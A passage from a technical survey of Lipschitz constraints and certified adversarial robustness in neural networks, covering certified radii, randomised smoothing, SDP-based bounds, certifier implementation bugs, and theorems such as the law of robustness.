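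A pairwise loss avoids Jacobians by comparing examples. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universal Offline Black-Box Optimization via Learning Language Model Embeddings*, train a language model to predict how well a design, such as a DNA sequence or a robot's body shape, will score on some objective, and then search for designs with high predicted scores. The search works better if neighbouring points in latent space have similar scores. For designs with scores yᵢ and latent positions zᵢ, the loss adds up

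max(0, |yᵢ − yⱼ|/‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ − L)

over all pairs from the same task, with L set to the median of the ratios.

Suppose three designs have scores of 0, 1 and 5 and lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line. The ratios of score difference to distance are 1, 4 and 2.5, so L, the median, is 2.5. Only the pair with scores 1 and 5 exceeds L, and training pushes these two designs apart. The constraint is mild because up to half of the pairs lie above the median, however smooth or rough the space is. The loss also applies only to the step from latent position to score. It does not limit how far a small edit to a design's description can move its latent position, and spreading all positions further apart lowers the loss while making them more sensitive to such edits.

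None of these latent penalties keeps different inputs a guaranteed distance apart. Residual blocks can do so. Let f(x) = x + g(x), and let g have a Lipschitz constant c smaller than 1. The correction can then never cancel the original difference between two inputs, and

(1 − c)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + c)‖x − x′‖,

which is the bi-Lipschitz condition. Spectral normalisation can hold g to the chosen c, as far as its estimates are accurate. Researchers use such blocks mainly to help a network recognise unfamiliar inputs.

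The gap between the two limits widens with depth. Ten blocks with c = 0.1 keep distances between 0.35 and 2.6 times their original size. With c = 0.5, the range is 0.001 to 58, which makes the lower limit nearly meaningless. The guarantee also requires every layer to have as many outputs as inputs. Luo and colleagues show that a semi-orthogonal matrix with fewer outputs than inputs preserves length in some directions and sends the others to zero. CPL layers have as many outputs as inputs but still have no lower limit, since −|x| maps 1 and −1 to the same value.

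### The methods side by side

The guarantees in this table assume activations with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

| Method | What it constrains | Where | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-gradient penalty | Slope of the loss | At training points | None | Double backpropagation, or one extra ordinary pass |
| Spectral norm penalty | Largest singular value of each layer | Whole input space | No limit fixed in advance | A norm estimate per update |
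| Parseval term | All singular values | Whole input space | No limit fixed in advance | A few matrix products per update |
| Spectral normalisation | Largest singular value | Whole input space | Approximate, since estimates are too low | Two matrix-vector products per update |
| Exponential | All singular values | Whole input space | Yes, up to truncation | A series at each step |
| Cayley transform | All singular values | Whole input space | Yes | A matrix inverse at each step |
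| AOL | Largest singular value | Whole input space | Yes | One matrix product at each step |
| CPL | Constant of a residual layer | Whole input space | Yes, if the norm estimate is accurate | A second multiplication, also after training |
| SLL | Constant of a residual layer | Whole input space | Yes | The same, plus the AOL rescaling |
| LipNeXt's update | All singular values | Whole input space | Yes, up to truncation between resets | Up to five matrix products per update |
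| Contractive autoencoder | Encoder's Jacobian | At training points | None | Computing the Jacobian |
| Pairwise Lipschitz loss | Change in score per unit of latent distance | Pairs of training examples | None | Grows with the square of the number of examples compared |
| Bi-Lipschitz residual block | Stretching and shrinking | Whole input space | Yes, if the bound on g holds | Spectral normalisation of g |

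## What a sensitivity bound proves about robustness

A classifier's label changes only where its two highest scores are equal. If the scores have a known Lipschitz constant, the gap between the top two gives a lower bound on the distance to the nearest such point. One ordinary run of the network then yields both a label and a certified radius within which that label cannot change.

### From margin to certified radius

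Let F(x) be the list of scores at an input x, let L be its Lipschitz constant in the l2 norm, and let y be the label with the highest score. An attacker adds δ to the input, which changes the list of scores by Δ. For any other label j:

1. The Lipschitz condition gives ‖Δ‖ ≤ L‖δ‖.
2. For a given length of Δ, the gap between y and j shrinks most when y's score falls, j's score rises by the same amount and all other scores stay where they are. Each of the two then moves by ‖Δ‖/√2, so the gap shrinks by √2·‖Δ‖.
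3. The gap therefore shrinks by at most √2·L‖δ‖, and it stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ is below (F_y(x) − F_j(x))/(√2·L).

The closest competitor has the smallest gap, which is the margin M. The prediction therefore cannot change within a distance of

M/(√2·L).

In the l-infinity norm both scores can move by the full amount, so 2 replaces √2.

If L is 1 and the scores are 2.1, 1.3 and 0.4, the margin is 0.8 and the certified radius is 0.57. A common test radius for small colour photographs is 36/255, or about 0.141, which is equal to changing one colour channel of one pixel by 36 brightness steps. Certifying this radius requires a margin of 0.20, and certifying a radius of 1 requires a margin of 1.41. If L is 10, both margins must be ten times larger.

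A wide margin by itself guarantees little robustness. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same CIFAR-10 photograph. A ResNet-56, a standard classifier without a Lipschitz constraint, has a margin of 10.2, but its label changes at a measured distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network has a margin of only 0.34, which certifies a radius of about 0.24. That radius is a guaranteed minimum, so the network's nearest boundary may be further away.

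The factor √2·L allows for the worst possible pair of labels, and a separate bound for each pair can be much lower. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) computes the bound for a pair by multiplying the spectral norms of all layers but the last by the length of the difference between the two labels' rows in the last weight matrix. Suppose a network with two labels has a last weight matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). That matrix has a spectral norm of 1.34, so the general formula uses √2 × 1.34 = 1.90 for the last layer. The difference between the rows has length 0.63, which makes the certified radius three times as large.

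Even with the exact constant, the certificate usually understates the distance to the boundary, because the scores rarely change at the maximum rate all the way there. Brau and colleagues describe an exception for problems with two labels. If the gap between the two scores has a gradient of length exactly 1 around the boundary, the gap equals the distance to the boundary for nearby inputs. Networks designed to have this property are called signed distance classifiers.

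### Stable but possibly wrong

The proof does not use the correct label, so a wrong answer can also be certified. Murray (2026), *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, gives figures for a network that sorted 500,000 particle-physics events into two classes and was right on 71.9% of them. The certifier gave 82.9% of the events a radius of at least 0.1, but only 62.7% were both certified and correct. About 20% of all events therefore had certified wrong answers, and these made up nearly three-quarters of the network's errors.

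Researchers report certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. It equals clean accuracy at ε = 0 and never rises as ε grows. For the physics network, it is 62.7% at ε = 0.1.

Certified robust accuracy is a lower limit on the true robust accuracy, since an input without a certificate may still be robust. Attacks supply an upper limit. For an MNIST network at radius 0.3, Tobler and colleagues certified 95.74% of predictions as stable, and their attacks left the label unchanged on 97.46%, so the true share lies in the narrow range between them. The range is much wider for a CIFAR-10 network at radius 0.141. Murray reports that 46.1% of the test images were certified and that attacks changed the prediction on at least 33.4%, which leaves 20.5% undecided.

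A deployed network may receive an image that someone has already altered. If the received image has a certified radius of at least ε, the network gives any original within ε of it the same label, so an alteration of that size did not change the prediction. A certifier therefore has to check each new input. A good score on a clean test set only indicates how often the check is likely to succeed.

### Tighter bounds for a trained network

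The certified radius is inversely proportional to the bound on L, so a loose bound can make a certificate useless. *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks* (Delattre and Cao, 2025) gives the example of a 110-layer linear network with a Lipschitz constant of about 235 and a product bound of about 10¹⁰. With a margin of 10, the true constant certifies a radius of 0.03, while the product bound certifies a radius of less than a billionth.

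The Lipschitz constant of a linear network is the spectral norm of the product of its weight matrices. ReLUs make the constant much harder to compute. With one hidden layer, the Jacobian is W₂DW₁, where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. The Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm of this Jacobian over all the activation patterns that inputs can produce. A hundred units allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, and the weights and biases determine which of them occur. Exact algorithms can skip many patterns, but their running time still grows exponentially in the worst case.

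Semidefinite programs avoid the search by using one fact about the ReLU. If its input changes by a, its output changes by some b between 0 and a, so b(a − b) is never negative. Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026), in *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, write out the resulting program for a network with one hidden layer and one output. Let d be the change in the input, aⱼ and bⱼ the changes in the input and output of hidden unit j, and αⱼ that unit's weight in the output. The program looks for the smallest ρ, and for non-negative multipliers λⱼ, such that

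(Σⱼ αⱼbⱼ)² + 2Σⱼ λⱼbⱼ(aⱼ − bⱼ) ≤ ρ‖d‖²

for all values of d and bⱼ. The left side is never smaller than the squared change in the output, so √ρ is a Lipschitz bound. The condition amounts to a certain matrix having no positive eigenvalues, and standard software can solve problems of this form efficiently.

For example, take ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x). The product bound is √13 × √2 = 5.1. With multipliers of 1 and 1.5, the left side of the condition becomes

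(b₁ − b₂)² + 2b₁(3d − b₁) + 3b₂(2d − b₂) = 9d² − (3d − b₁ − b₂)² − b₂²,

which is at most 9d². The bound is therefore 3.

The function's true constant is 1, because it equals ReLU(x). The program doesn't find this value because it doesn't take biases into account, a weakness that *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyses in detail. If the second term were ReLU(2x − 1), the slope between 0 and 0.5 would be 3. The program must allow for this case, since it uses the same weights whatever the biases are.

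The best-known program of this type is LipSDP, which Fazlyab and co-workers published in 2019. Its original version also allowed multipliers that link different units, but other researchers found counterexamples to it. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) avoids these by using one multiplier per unit, as above. LipSDP's matrix grows with the network's depth, so later methods split the problem by layer. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), one of these methods, ECLipsE, gives bounds nearly as tight as LipSDP's, and a faster version gives looser ones.

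Some of the improvement is possible without a semidefinite program. Rescaling ReLU weights, which can be done separately for each unit, changes a network's measured flatness and its product bound but not its function. Kuang and colleagues searched for the best rescaling of a three-layer MNIST network and lowered the bound from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds. ECLipsE reached 17.88 but took 4 minutes and 46 seconds.

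### Training for a tight product bound

Kuang and colleagues then reverse the usual approach. Rather than analyse a finished network more cleverly, they train networks for which the simple product is already a good estimate. Training minimises

loss + μK,

where K is the product bound. At intervals, the algorithm multiplies μ by K/L*, where L* is the target. The penalty grows while the bound is too high and shrinks once it is below the target.

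This can work because many different sets of weights compute nearly the same function, and some have a much lower product bound than others. Kuang and colleagues prove this for a simple case, a deep linear network whose matrices multiply to the identity. The lowest possible product of spectral norms is then 1, which is also the network's true Lipschitz constant.

They also replace the ReLU with a pair of functions, x → (cos x, sin x). A ReLU that is off has a slope of zero, which the product bound does not take into account. For example, ReLU(−1000·ReLU(1000x)) is zero for every x but has a product bound of a million. The derivative of the cosine-sine pair is (−sin x, cos x), which has length 1 everywhere. The pair also makes biases inside the activation unnecessary, because

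sin(x + b) = sin b · cos x + cos b · sin x,

so ordinary weights can do the same job. If two shifted waves cancel, their combined weights are zero, and the product bound is zero as well.

An MNIST experiment compared this method with four kinds of layers that have a built-in bound, at ten target bounds from 10 to 100. The method had the lowest training loss at the seven loosest targets, and CPL had the lowest at the three tightest. The penalty was effective with ordinary ReLUs at loose targets, but at a target of 10 the ReLU version's loss was six times that of the cosine-sine version. Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method at every target, so the lower training loss made little practical difference on this easy dataset. The experiment compared losses at a fixed bound, not certified radii.

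### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with any base classifier f and requires no sensitivity bound on it. The method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input and returns the label that f gives most often. The certificate applies to this majority vote, not to f itself.

Let p be the probability that f gives a noisy copy of x the label A. Moving x by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so p cannot change much. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how much it can fall:

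1. Of all base classifiers with the same p at x, the one whose p falls most has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, and the cloud moves straight towards it. The proof resembles that of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a statistical result about the best test for telling two distributions apart.
2. For that classifier, only a noisy copy's position along δ matters, and this position has a normal distribution. The boundary is therefore at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.
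3. After the move, the distance is σΦ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖, so the new probability is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

Φ⁻¹(p) thus falls by at most ‖δ‖/σ, and by the same argument rises by at most that much. As a function of x, it therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, however erratic f is. Brau and colleagues therefore describe smoothing as a Lipschitz constraint imposed by averaging rather than by the architecture.

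The certified radius follows as before. Let p_A and p_B be the probabilities of the most likely label and the runner-up. Each transformed probability can move by the full ‖δ‖/σ, so the gap between them shrinks by at most 2‖δ‖/σ, and the vote cannot change within

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.05, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.64) = 0.73. Cohen and colleagues also proved that these two probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

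Doubling σ would double the radius if the probabilities stayed the same, but heavier noise makes images harder to classify. On a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical l2 length of about 194, far more than any radius certified at that σ. The base classifier therefore has to train on noisy images, which lowers its accuracy. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier's clean accuracy fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.

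Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the certifier estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on p_A with 99.9% confidence. They used this bound as p_A and 1 minus the bound as p_B, which gives R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Certification took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image.

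The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all n copies get the same label, one can conclude at 99.9% confidence only that p_A is at least 0.001^(1/n). With 1,000 copies this caps the radius at about 2.5σ, and with 100,000 at about 3.8σ, so a hundredfold increase in computation raises the cap by only about half.

Predicting without a certificate takes far fewer copies. With 100 copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds. But the procedure abstains when the vote is too close, and an attacker can exploit this by moving the image to just inside the certified radius, where the true vote may be nearly tied. The label doesn't change there, but the classifier may often abstain.

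Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, reduce the computation by weakening the guarantee. They replace the full certificate with a quicker test, whose threshold they set using a sample of unlabelled images. On ImageNet at radius 0.14, ordinary smoothing with 2,000 copies certified 70% of images. With the quicker test, 56% passed, using 50 runs of the network to choose the label and one more for the test. On average, at most 5% of future images will both pass the test and be altered in a way that changes their label. This limit applies only to the average, not to any particular image or class, whereas ordinary smoothing limits the chance of error for each image.

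### From theorem to program

A mistake in the program that computes a certificate can invalidate it even if the theorem is correct. Tobler and colleagues examined the published code of GloRo, the training method that adds an artificial label. They took an ordinary MNIST classifier with no robustness training, then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. This leaves the function essentially unchanged, but GloRo's certifier then reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at radius 1.58. Among the 10,000 test images, they found 8,682 that the program had certified but that had adversarial examples within that radius.

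The cause was a safeguard against division by zero. Power iteration repeatedly rescales a vector to length 1, and the code added 10⁻⁹ to the length before dividing. For a layer with very small weights, 10⁻⁹ is larger than the length, so the vector comes out too short and the estimated norm is too low. In a small example, the code estimated a norm of 10⁻⁵ as 9.4 × 10⁻⁶.

Another bug made the program certify the output at any radius when all scores were equal, although such an input lies exactly on a decision boundary. Tobler and colleagues found that an attacker who knows the weights can find such inputs for MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 networks.

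Even a correct implementation of power iteration can overstate the certified radius, because it underestimates the layers' spectral norms and the radius is inversely proportional to their product, L. If the estimate for each of ten layers is 5% too low, the certified radius is 67% too large.

Tobler and colleagues instead use Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. It repeatedly replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, which squares every singular value. After n rounds, it takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never below the largest singular value. It then takes n more square roots to undo the squaring. The table compares the two methods on the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), whose spectral norm is 3.

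| Rounds | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.236 | 3.162 |
| 1 | 2.984 | 3.009 |
| 2 | 2.9998 | 3.0001 |

They wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved that it certifies only stable outputs. Its calculations use exact fractions and took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 one. On MNIST at radius 0.3, it certified 95.74% of the test images, only slightly fewer than the 95.76% certified by GloRo's own code.

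That proof still assumes the network itself computes with exact real numbers, but actual networks round after every operation. Murray searched for cases where rounding makes a certificate from this verified program false and found them for all three image networks, but only at radii of around a millionth or less. At the standard radii, the search found no false certificate for any ordinary test image.

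Someone who controls a network's weights can make rounding errors large enough to produce false robustness certificates. Murray added a bias of a million to each unit in an MNIST network's last hidden layer and cancelled it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. But the large numbers magnified the rounding errors, and for 24 of the approved images Murray found another image within the radius that the network classified differently. The same manipulation produced 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, where they made up 7.9% of the certificates issued.

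Using a larger Lipschitz constant does not fix this, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray's certifier therefore computes a separate limit on the rounding error at every input within the radius, and requires the margin to cover that as well. This lowered the share of certified inputs by between 0.2 and 6.1 percentage points on five of six networks. On CIFAR-10 the share fell from 46.1% to 18.9%, though measuring the network's rounding errors in higher precision before deployment raised it to 33.0%. These networks all used 32-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, the method could not certify any inputs. Brau and colleagues raise a related concern about LipNeXt, whose use of reduced precision makes its Lipschitz constant depend on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

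## What theorems say about the price of smoothness

Whether a classifier must lose accuracy to become smooth depends on how close together the classes are, how large the network is and how noisy its training labels are.

### Separated classes

If the classes are far enough apart, no loss is necessary. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, proved this for data in which any two inputs with different labels lie at least 2r apart. Their classifier measures the distance from an input to the nearest member of each class and picks the class with the smallest distance. The proof has three steps:

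1. An input from class y is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other class.
2. Moving the input by less than r changes each of these distances by less than r.
3. The distance to class y is then still below r and all the others are still above r, so the label stays y.

Dividing the distances by r gives scores with a Lipschitz constant of 1/r and a gap of at least 2 between the correct class and the rest. The argument works in any norm.

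Yang and colleagues then measured the separation of four image datasets in the l-infinity norm, including SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of ImageNet's classes. They excluded a few duplicated or very noisy images from the figures.

| Dataset | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image with another label | Smallest distance between training images with different labels | Usual attack size |
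|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

The theorem requires a distance of more than twice the attack size, and all four datasets have it. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two CIFAR-10 images count as separated in the l-infinity norm if just one of their 3,072 numbers differs by 0.212. The measurements also cover only the images in the datasets, whereas the theorem is about every image that could occur.

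The construction does not provide a training method either, because it requires the distance to every possible picture of a cat. If distances are measured only to the training images, it becomes nearest-neighbour classification, which gives a new image the label of the closest training image and may be wrong. The theorem therefore shows that an accurate and robust classifier can exist, but not that a network can learn it from the available data.

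### Any boundary, but not any margin

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2022) show in *Pay attention to your loss* that 1-Lipschitz networks can classify as accurately as ordinary ones, although many researchers have assumed they are too limited for difficult problems. If an ordinary network g has Lipschitz constant L, then g/L is 1-Lipschitz, and dividing all scores by the same number changes no label. The two networks therefore have the same accuracy and the same weaknesses. As a demonstration, they trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% training accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, after replacing the labels with random ones.

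The constraint therefore limits the margins but doesn't restrict the shape of the decision boundary. If g has a margin of 10 and a Lipschitz constant L of 10,000, g/L has a margin of 0.001, which certifies only a tiny radius. Larger certified radii may require a different boundary, and the loss function determines how far training moves it.

Béthune and colleagues analyse this for cross-entropy on scores multiplied by a number τ, the inverse of the temperature in Prach's loss. A large τ favours accuracy on the training data. As τ approaches zero, training maximises the average certified radius, with the radii of wrong answers counted as negative. The resulting classifier can be very poor. Suppose two classes alternate along a line, with a few extra points of one class at the far left and a few of the other at the far right. The function with the best average then rises steadily from left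 to right, and its single boundary misclassifies about half of the alternating points.

Common software sets τ to 1 by default, and Béthune and colleagues partly blame this for the poor reputation of 1-Lipschitz networks. A 1-Lipschitz network cannot bring cross-entropy to zero because its margins are limited. They prove that an ordinary network's Lipschitz constant grows without limit as its cross-entropy approaches zero, which it can do.

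### Which architectures can approximate every smooth function

These results concern 1-Lipschitz functions in general, but a given architecture may be able to produce only some of them. For instance, ReLU networks with norm-limited layers cannot produce |x| at its full slope. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) proved in *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* that MaxMin networks, which sort pairs of numbers, can approximate every single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region if each layer is suitably limited.

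The proof adapts the Stone-Weierstrass theorem, a classical result on approximation. It requires a family of 1-Lipschitz functions with two properties:

1. For any two points, and any two values that differ by no more than the distance between the points, some function in the family takes those values there.
2. The larger of any two functions in the family, and the smaller, also belong to it.

Any such family can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function, and sorting two values gives both their maximum and their minimum. Anil and colleagues proved their theorem for networks whose layers have bounded l-infinity norms. They left open whether it also holds for bounds on the spectral norm, which are more common in practice.

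ReLU networks can achieve the same in residual form. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, use the same layers as CPL. One such layer turns the pair (a, b) into

(a + ReLU(b − a), b − ReLU(b − a)),

which is the larger number followed by the smaller. Their first theorem lets the width and depth grow and does not limit the norm of the initial linear map, so such networks are hard to keep 1-Lipschitz in training. Their second theorem inserts norm-limited linear maps between the residual layers, which allows a fixed width and a simple constraint on every layer.

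The proof is harder for networks with several outputs, because taking the larger value in each position can break the Lipschitz constraint. For example, the functions (x, 0) and (0, x) both have a Lipschitz constant of 1, but for positive x the larger values are (x, x), which has a constant of √2. Murari and colleagues extend their first result to vector outputs, but they prove only that suitable networks exist and don't determine how large they must be.

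*Approximation and estimation with Lipschitz-constrained GroupSort2 networks* (González-Sanz, Kunkel and Langer, 2026) shows that a sorting network with a single output and S parameters can reach an error of order S^(−α/q), where q is the target function's number of inputs and α its smoothness (roughly, the number of bounded derivatives). With α = 2 and q = 10, halving the error takes 32 times as many parameters. For α above 1, the network's Lipschitz constant stays below a fixed limit however small the error becomes, and up to logarithmic factors no class of networks of similar complexity has a better rate. Limiting steepness therefore has little effect on the rate here, though that limit may be higher than the target function's own Lipschitz constant.

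### The law of robustness

Network size matters more when the training labels contain noise. Suppose that the labels are numbers between −1 and 1 and are partly random, so that even the best predictor has an average squared error of σ². A network whose training error is σ² − ε has fitted some of the noise. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that if the network has p parameters and there are n training examples in d dimensions, then, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

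L ≥ (ε/σ)·√(nd/p).

Fitting n noisy labels takes about n parameters, but about n·d if the Lipschitz constant must not grow with n or the input dimension d.

The law makes three assumptions. First, the labels contain noise. Second, the parameters are not extremely large, and small changes to them have limited effects on the output. Third, the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that the values of any smooth function cluster tightly around their average. For an L-Lipschitz function, the chance that a value differs from the average by t or more is at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)) for some constant c. Gaussian inputs scaled to a typical length of 1 and inputs spread evenly over a sphere both satisfy this.

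The idea of the proof is easiest to see with random labels of 1 and −1:

1. Fix one L-Lipschitz function. To fit the data, it must equal 1 on about half of the inputs and −1 on the rest. Because its values cluster, at least one of these two values is rare, with a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²).
2. The inputs are independent, so the chance that this function fits all of them is at most about exp(−nd/L²).
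3. A network with p parameters can represent roughly eᵖ distinguishable functions. The chance that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless p is at least nd/L².

MNIST has 60,000 training images in 784 dimensions, so n·d is about 47 million. If we ignore the constants and the factor ε/σ, a network with 60,000 parameters that fits noisy labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least 28. The lower bound is 10 with 470,000 parameters and 1 with 47 million.

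Real images vary in fewer ways than their pixel count suggests. Bubeck and Sellke assume an effective dimension of 15 to 150 for MNIST, which lowers the number of parameters required to one to ten million. In earlier experiments by other researchers, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around three million. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimate 10 to 100 billion parameters, when robustly trained networks had 0.1 to 1 billion. They call this comparison "highly speculative", partly because the experiments measured robust test accuracy in the l-infinity norm, while the law concerns training error and the l2 norm.

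The factor d depends on the assumption about the inputs. For arbitrary data in a bounded region, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves only L ≥ √(n/p), up to constants, which requires no more parameters than fitting the labels. The paper also proves a lower bound on L of order n^(1/d) for networks of any size, because many points in a bounded region must lie close together. For MNIST, this second bound is about 1.01 with d = 784 and about 3 with d = 10.

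Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, allows inputs with a weaker form of clustering. The original law still holds as long as p times a logarithmic factor is at most about 61n. For larger networks the bound weakens, and in high dimensions the number of parameters it requires for a smooth fit falls from order n·d to order n·√d. Peter shows that this weakening is unavoidable for some distributions.

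The law can also fail when the weights are unbounded, as Bubeck and Sellke showed by constructing three-layer networks that violate it. Two-layer networks cannot violate it if their activation is piecewise linear, like the ReLU. In *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, Shmalo (2026) proved that such a network with m hidden neurons, fitted to n training examples, has a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(n/m), up to a logarithmic factor, so a smooth fit takes about one neuron per training example.

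The Lipschitz constant is the wrong measure of a classifier's robustness, since dividing every score by 10 lowers it without changing any prediction. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. Under similar assumptions, a classifier that fits noisy labels with about n parameters has an average distance of order 1/√d at most. For inputs of length 1 in 784 dimensions, 1/√d is about 0.04. Keeping the distance from shrinking as d grows requires about n·d parameters, as before.

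All these theorems give necessary conditions, so a large network can still be steep. Peter cites work by Bombari and co-workers on two simplified models. Random-features models, which keep their hidden weights at random values, stayed fragile at every size. Some neural tangent kernel models, which approximate the training of very wide networks, became robust once p reached about n·d. The law also does not apply if training stops before the network fits the noise. It concerns only the network's steepest point, and Bubeck and Sellke note that the typical slope can be exponentially small even in a network that fits every label.

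### From training data to test data

Bubeck and Sellke show by construction that about n·d parameters can be enough to fit n training points in d dimensions smoothly. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere almost always lie at least 1 apart, so one can place a smooth bump at each training point, with the label as its height, and set the function to zero elsewhere. This function takes n(d + 1) numbers to specify, fits every label and has a moderate Lipschitz constant, but it is useless in practice because it outputs zero for almost every new input. A smooth fit to the training data therefore does not guarantee good test accuracy.

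*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies the connection. If a network with Lipschitz constant L has a training error of e and an attacker can move each input by ρ, the worst-case training error is at most (√e + Lρ)². No predictor can have an average error below σ², the variance of the label noise, on new data. With σ² = 0.25, e = 0.01, L = 2 and ρ = 0.1, the worst-case error is at most 0.09 on the training data and at least 0.25 on new data. A smooth network that has fitted noise therefore looks more robust on its training set than it is.

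They turn this gap into a lower bound on L. Over all bounded Lipschitz functions, the bound is of order n^(1/d), the same as that of Wu and colleagues. Among functions with a small expected loss under attack, it also depends on ρ. Neither version contains the number of parameters, so whether n·d parameters help on test data remains open. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also places the difficulty in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data.

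### Where robustness costs accuracy

When classes overlap, accuracy and robustness can conflict. Yang and colleagues discuss an example by Tsipras and co-workers in which each label is 1 or −1. The first input equals the label but occasionally has the wrong sign. Each of the other inputs is a noisy number that weakly indicates the label, with a mean of r times the label.

Suppose the first input is right 95% of the time and there are 400 hints with r = 0.15 and noise of standard deviation 1. Averaging the hints reduces the noise to 0.05, so their average has the right sign 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every input by 0.3, which is 2r, can flip the sign of every hint's mean, and the average is then right only 0.1% of the time. A classifier that uses only the first input withstands this attack but is at most 95% accurate. Tsipras and co-workers proved that in their example every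 highly accurate classifier is vulnerable to this kind of attack.

The proof holds only for attacks of size at least 2r and classes that overlap. Yang and colleagues object that the usual attacks on images are much smaller than the distances between classes, and conclude that image classification has no inherent trade-off. The example shows that a trade-off can exist, but whether images have one depends on how well the separation in the four datasets holds for other images.

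Even continuity, a weaker condition than a Lipschitz limit, can restrict what a filter achieves. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Defense Trilemma* that no continuous filter on a connected input space can leave all safe inputs unchanged and make every unsafe one safe. Their theorem does not cover changes to the model itself or filters that reject inputs.

In randomised smoothing, l-infinity guarantees weaken as images get larger, because a given l2 radius R certifies an l-infinity radius of only R/√d for an image made of d numbers. With Gaussian noise, the vote's probabilities alone cannot justify a larger radius. This is because the worst base classifier in the proof by Cohen and colleagues has a flat boundary perpendicular to the attack, and an l-infinity attacker can move straight towards such a boundary by changing all the numbers equally.

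For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, certifying a change of 8 brightness steps out of 255 in every colour value would take an l2 radius of 12.2. With 100,000 noisy copies, the certified radius is at most about 3.8σ, so σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the full brightness range, and the noise would hide the image. A particular smoothed classifier may still withstand larger changes than this method can certify.

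## Measurements on networks trained without a smoothness constraint

Nobody can compute the Lipschitz constant of a large network exactly. For networks trained without a smoothness constraint, researchers instead measure the network's steepness at sample inputs and compare the result with a provable upper bound on the constant.

### Three estimators

The simplest estimate of a network's Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian over a sample of inputs. This can only be too low, because the network may be steeper at inputs outside the sample. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, sampled the training data and used the product bound as the upper limit. They also divided output distance by input distance for pairs of examples, which gave 8.8 for one trained network, compared with 19.4 from the Jacobians. A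 pair's ratio averages the slope along the line between two inputs, so it misses short steep stretches.

Extreme-value estimation, which Luo and colleagues include in their review, is meant to correct for the limited sample. Weng and co-workers introduced it for neural networks in 2018. The method draws batches of random points near an input, records the largest gradient in each batch, and fits a probability distribution to these maxima. The upper end of the distribution is the estimate of the local Lipschitz constant. This estimate can be too high or too low, so it is not a bound. If a steep region fills a billionth of the volume, a million random points have a 99.9% chance of missing it, in which case the fitted distribution does not reflect it.

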